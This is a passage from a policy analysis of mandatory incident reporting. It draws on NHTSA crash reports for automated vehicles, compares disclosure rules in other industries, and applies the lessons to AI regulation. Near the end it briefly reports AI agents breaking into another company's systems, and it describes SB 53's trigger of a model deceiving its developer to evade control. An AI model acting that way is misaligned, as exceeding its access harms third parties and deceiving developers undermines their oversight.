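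By August 2026, companies had made 3,773 filings about automated driving systems. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) removed superseded versions, duplicates, crashes in car parks and cases where nobody had verified that the system was on, which left 2,668 separate crashes. NHTSA now expects many more reports, about 5,400 a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for driver assistance (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The reporting order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

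### Investigations and recalls

In May 2026 the reports prompted an investigation of Avride, whose automated cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes 16 crashes in which the cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid obstacles. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. One such crash would probably have attracted little notice, but together they suggested a common fault. Avride recalled 223 systems in August.

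Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) says that on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened, the company finished installing the software that corrected the lane changes. The investigation therefore did not cause the main repair. Avride also knew about its own crashes without having to report them. The investigation did prompt a wider review, which drew on the company's records of near misses. During that review, Avride began installing an extra collision warning for its safety drivers.

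Timing is also the main evidence in a larger case. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving was involved in a fatal crash in November 2023, and Tesla reported it the following June. One day after filing the report, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when glare, dust or similar conditions impair its cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Whatever led Tesla to file the report may also have prompted the update, so the report may not have been the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024, after four reported crashes, and moved it to a more advanced stage in March 2026. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes the agency had identified.

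The order has therefore helped NHTSA notice faults that it could not easily have seen from individual crashes. It is harder to show that the order made companies spend more on safety, since they may repair some faults before the agency asks.

### Why raw counts mislead

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) shows how much these missing figures matter. It counts 648 crashes of Waymo robotaxis in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and estimates the miles driven in each city from figures Waymo has published. The last column divides crashes by estimated miles.

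| City | Reported crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Austin has the fewest crashes but the highest estimated crash rate. That rate is probably too high, because the estimate divides recent miles among the cities by their shares of all the miles Waymo has ever driven. Austin's service is newer, so its share of recent miles is probably larger than its share of all miles.

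Crash reports are an even worse basis for comparing companies. Waymo accounts for 68% of them, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so a simple count would make it look like the most dangerous operator. Yet a study that Jang cites found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in police-reportable crashes 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas. (The two figures match by coincidence.) NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, adds that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more.

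The reporting triggers can also distort the figures. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the reporting company's vehicle needed towing, and 159 after which the other party's did. Robotaxi companies tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is a poor measure of severity. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could reflect the new threshold in that year's amendment rather than better driving.

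NHTSA has declined to collect mileage routinely. It describes the order as an early warning system for defects and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes watching for incidents from comparing systems.

### Does compulsory disclosure change conduct?

The best evidence on mandatory reporting comes from other industries. In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and co-authors (2021), cited by Saeri and colleagues, found that these companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, with no significant change in profit margins. The study used emissions data that companies were already reporting to the European carbon market, so the cut was not just a change in what they chose to publish.

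Mining is closer to AI safety because it involves accidents. The Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that file with the SEC to include their safety records in financial reports, although the mine safety regulator already published those records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) found that safety citations then fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, compared with mines whose owners did not file. Mines report their own injuries and could hide some, but inspectors issue the citations. The result suggests that showing investors information that is already public can be enough to change behaviour.

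Disclosure duties may also help explain why companies rank data leaks so high. In the early 2000s, American states began requiring firms to notify people whose records had leaked. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. Some of that reduction may have come from customers protecting themselves after a warning. No comparable law requires banks to notify people their models have wrongly refused.

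Publication can also harm some people. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. A chatbot company that had to publish every conversation ending in self-harm might refuse to talk to anyone who mentioned suicide, including people a careful answer would have helped.

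The 8% figure from emissions disclosure is a poor forecast for AI. A factory's emissions are a single quantity that an independent verifier can check, but the number of AI incidents depends on definitions and on how hard a company looks. A company can therefore lower its count without making anything safer. Disclosure is more likely to work as it did for emissions when the harm is one that outsiders can measure independently, as police and insurers can with crashes.

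### Under-reporting and the fear of lawsuits

Companies do not always report on time or in full. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months after the crashes, and Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA lists more than 100 possibly late reports and asks why the company had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper, killed four people.

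Other companies may not know about the incidents they should report. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month afterwards. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that Ford was collecting data from its cars for its own purposes but had not designed the system to send crash data. If a company has to report only the crashes it knows about, it has a reason not to look for them. A bank that had to report wrongful refusals but did not have to test for them would have the same incentive.

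In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise gave NHTSA a video, but its first two written reports omitted the dragging. It paid a $1.5 million penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The consent order also required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code, the kind of information that the general order does not require.

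A simple calculation shows when a company that cares only about money will report. Let L be the cost of the lawsuits and bad publicity that a report would bring, q the chance that the regulator finds out anyway, and F the penalty for concealment. Reporting costs L. Concealment costs q(L + F) on average. The company therefore reports only if

F > L(1 − q)/q

If a report would cost the company $2 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty must exceed $18 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. At the same chance of discovery, California's maximum of $1 million would be enough only if the report cost the company less than about $111,000. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would reduce the necessary penalty for the $2 million report to $2 million, so protecting whistleblowers, as SB 53 does, may achieve more than a larger fine.

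Aviation lowers L instead. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their employer, but the warning never reached the crew who died. The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The regulator does not use these reports to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which have their own compulsory reporting rules.

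The aviation reporting scheme is a good answer to the fear of lawsuits, but only part of it carries over to AI. It protects individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, and could protect an engineer at an AI company in the same way. A company facing a class action needs a different protection. American law bars the use of official accident investigators' reports as evidence in damages suits, but victims can still sue on other evidence. A similar rule for AI incident reports would encourage candour without taking away anyone's right to sue. Pilots also have a personal reason to report hazards, because they fly in the same aircraft as their passengers, whereas a bank's analyst isn't harmed when her model wrongly refuses an applicant.

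### Triggers that follow the regulator's ranking

Under mandatory reporting, companies report the kinds of incidents that the regulator has already identified as a concern. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said that no collisions had resulted, so a rule that covers only crashes would have missed the problem. The company recalled its software in December 2025, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents occurred after the date of the fix. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance may also endanger a patient without a collision. NHTSA's head said in July 2026 that there was a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

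NHTSA heard about these hazards in other ways, including through complaints and the press. It has refused to add near misses to the order because reporting them would mean extra work for companies. But Avride already kept such records, so the extra work might be small for some companies. The public seems to want broader reporting requirements. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans wanted companies to report collisions "or other incidents that jeopardize safety".

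The triggers for powerful AI models are even narrower. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under SB 53, such an event must be reported only if a model deceived its developer to evade control, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A break-in that harms another company can therefore be exempt from reporting.

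The EU's definition is the most likely to cover the refused loan applicant, because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A refusal that amounts to unlawful discrimination could qualify, but an ordinary mistake about a creditworthy applicant would not. As Saeri and colleagues observe, the AI Act also does not require companies to report the AI risks they face or create, so a bank need not disclose a risk that has not yet led to an incident.

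Periodic reporting would suit this harm better than incident reports. A regulator could require each bank to repeat the South African lender's experiment on a small scale and report how many of the randomly approved applicants repaid, broken down by sex and other characteristics. The regulator would not have to wait for someone to notice an error. An open category for "other serious harm", which affected people could also use, would help with risks that nobody had thought to list.

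### Confidential or public reports

Confidentiality encourages developers to report frankly and keeps dangerous details from attackers. If a developer discovers that its model can help people make a biological weapon, publishing the method would be reckless. But confidentiality also prevents customers, investors and researchers from responding to incidents, which leaves the response to a regulator who may be busy or unwilling to act. California's anonymised summaries may reveal very little, because so few developers are large enough to be covered.

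As a compromise, NHTSA publishes most of each report but lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash, which is often what a reader most needs. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what the public can learn about such cases. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

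Unredacted accounts can also mislead, because the company writes them. In 26 crashes, the coded data on where the vehicles made contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party. When a language model was given only the companies' written accounts, its result matched the coded data in seven of those crashes. Jang could find this discrepancy only because NHTSA also publishes the coded data.

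A sensible rule would make public the date, the product, the type of harm, the number of people affected and some measure of how much the product is used. Security details and the company's analysis of the cause could stay with the regulator. Publicity will do less for strangers than for customers or investors, as Armour and colleagues' study of share prices suggests. When the person harmed is a pedestrian or a refused applicant's husband, a published report may cost the company little unless the regulator also has the power to order a repair and uses it.
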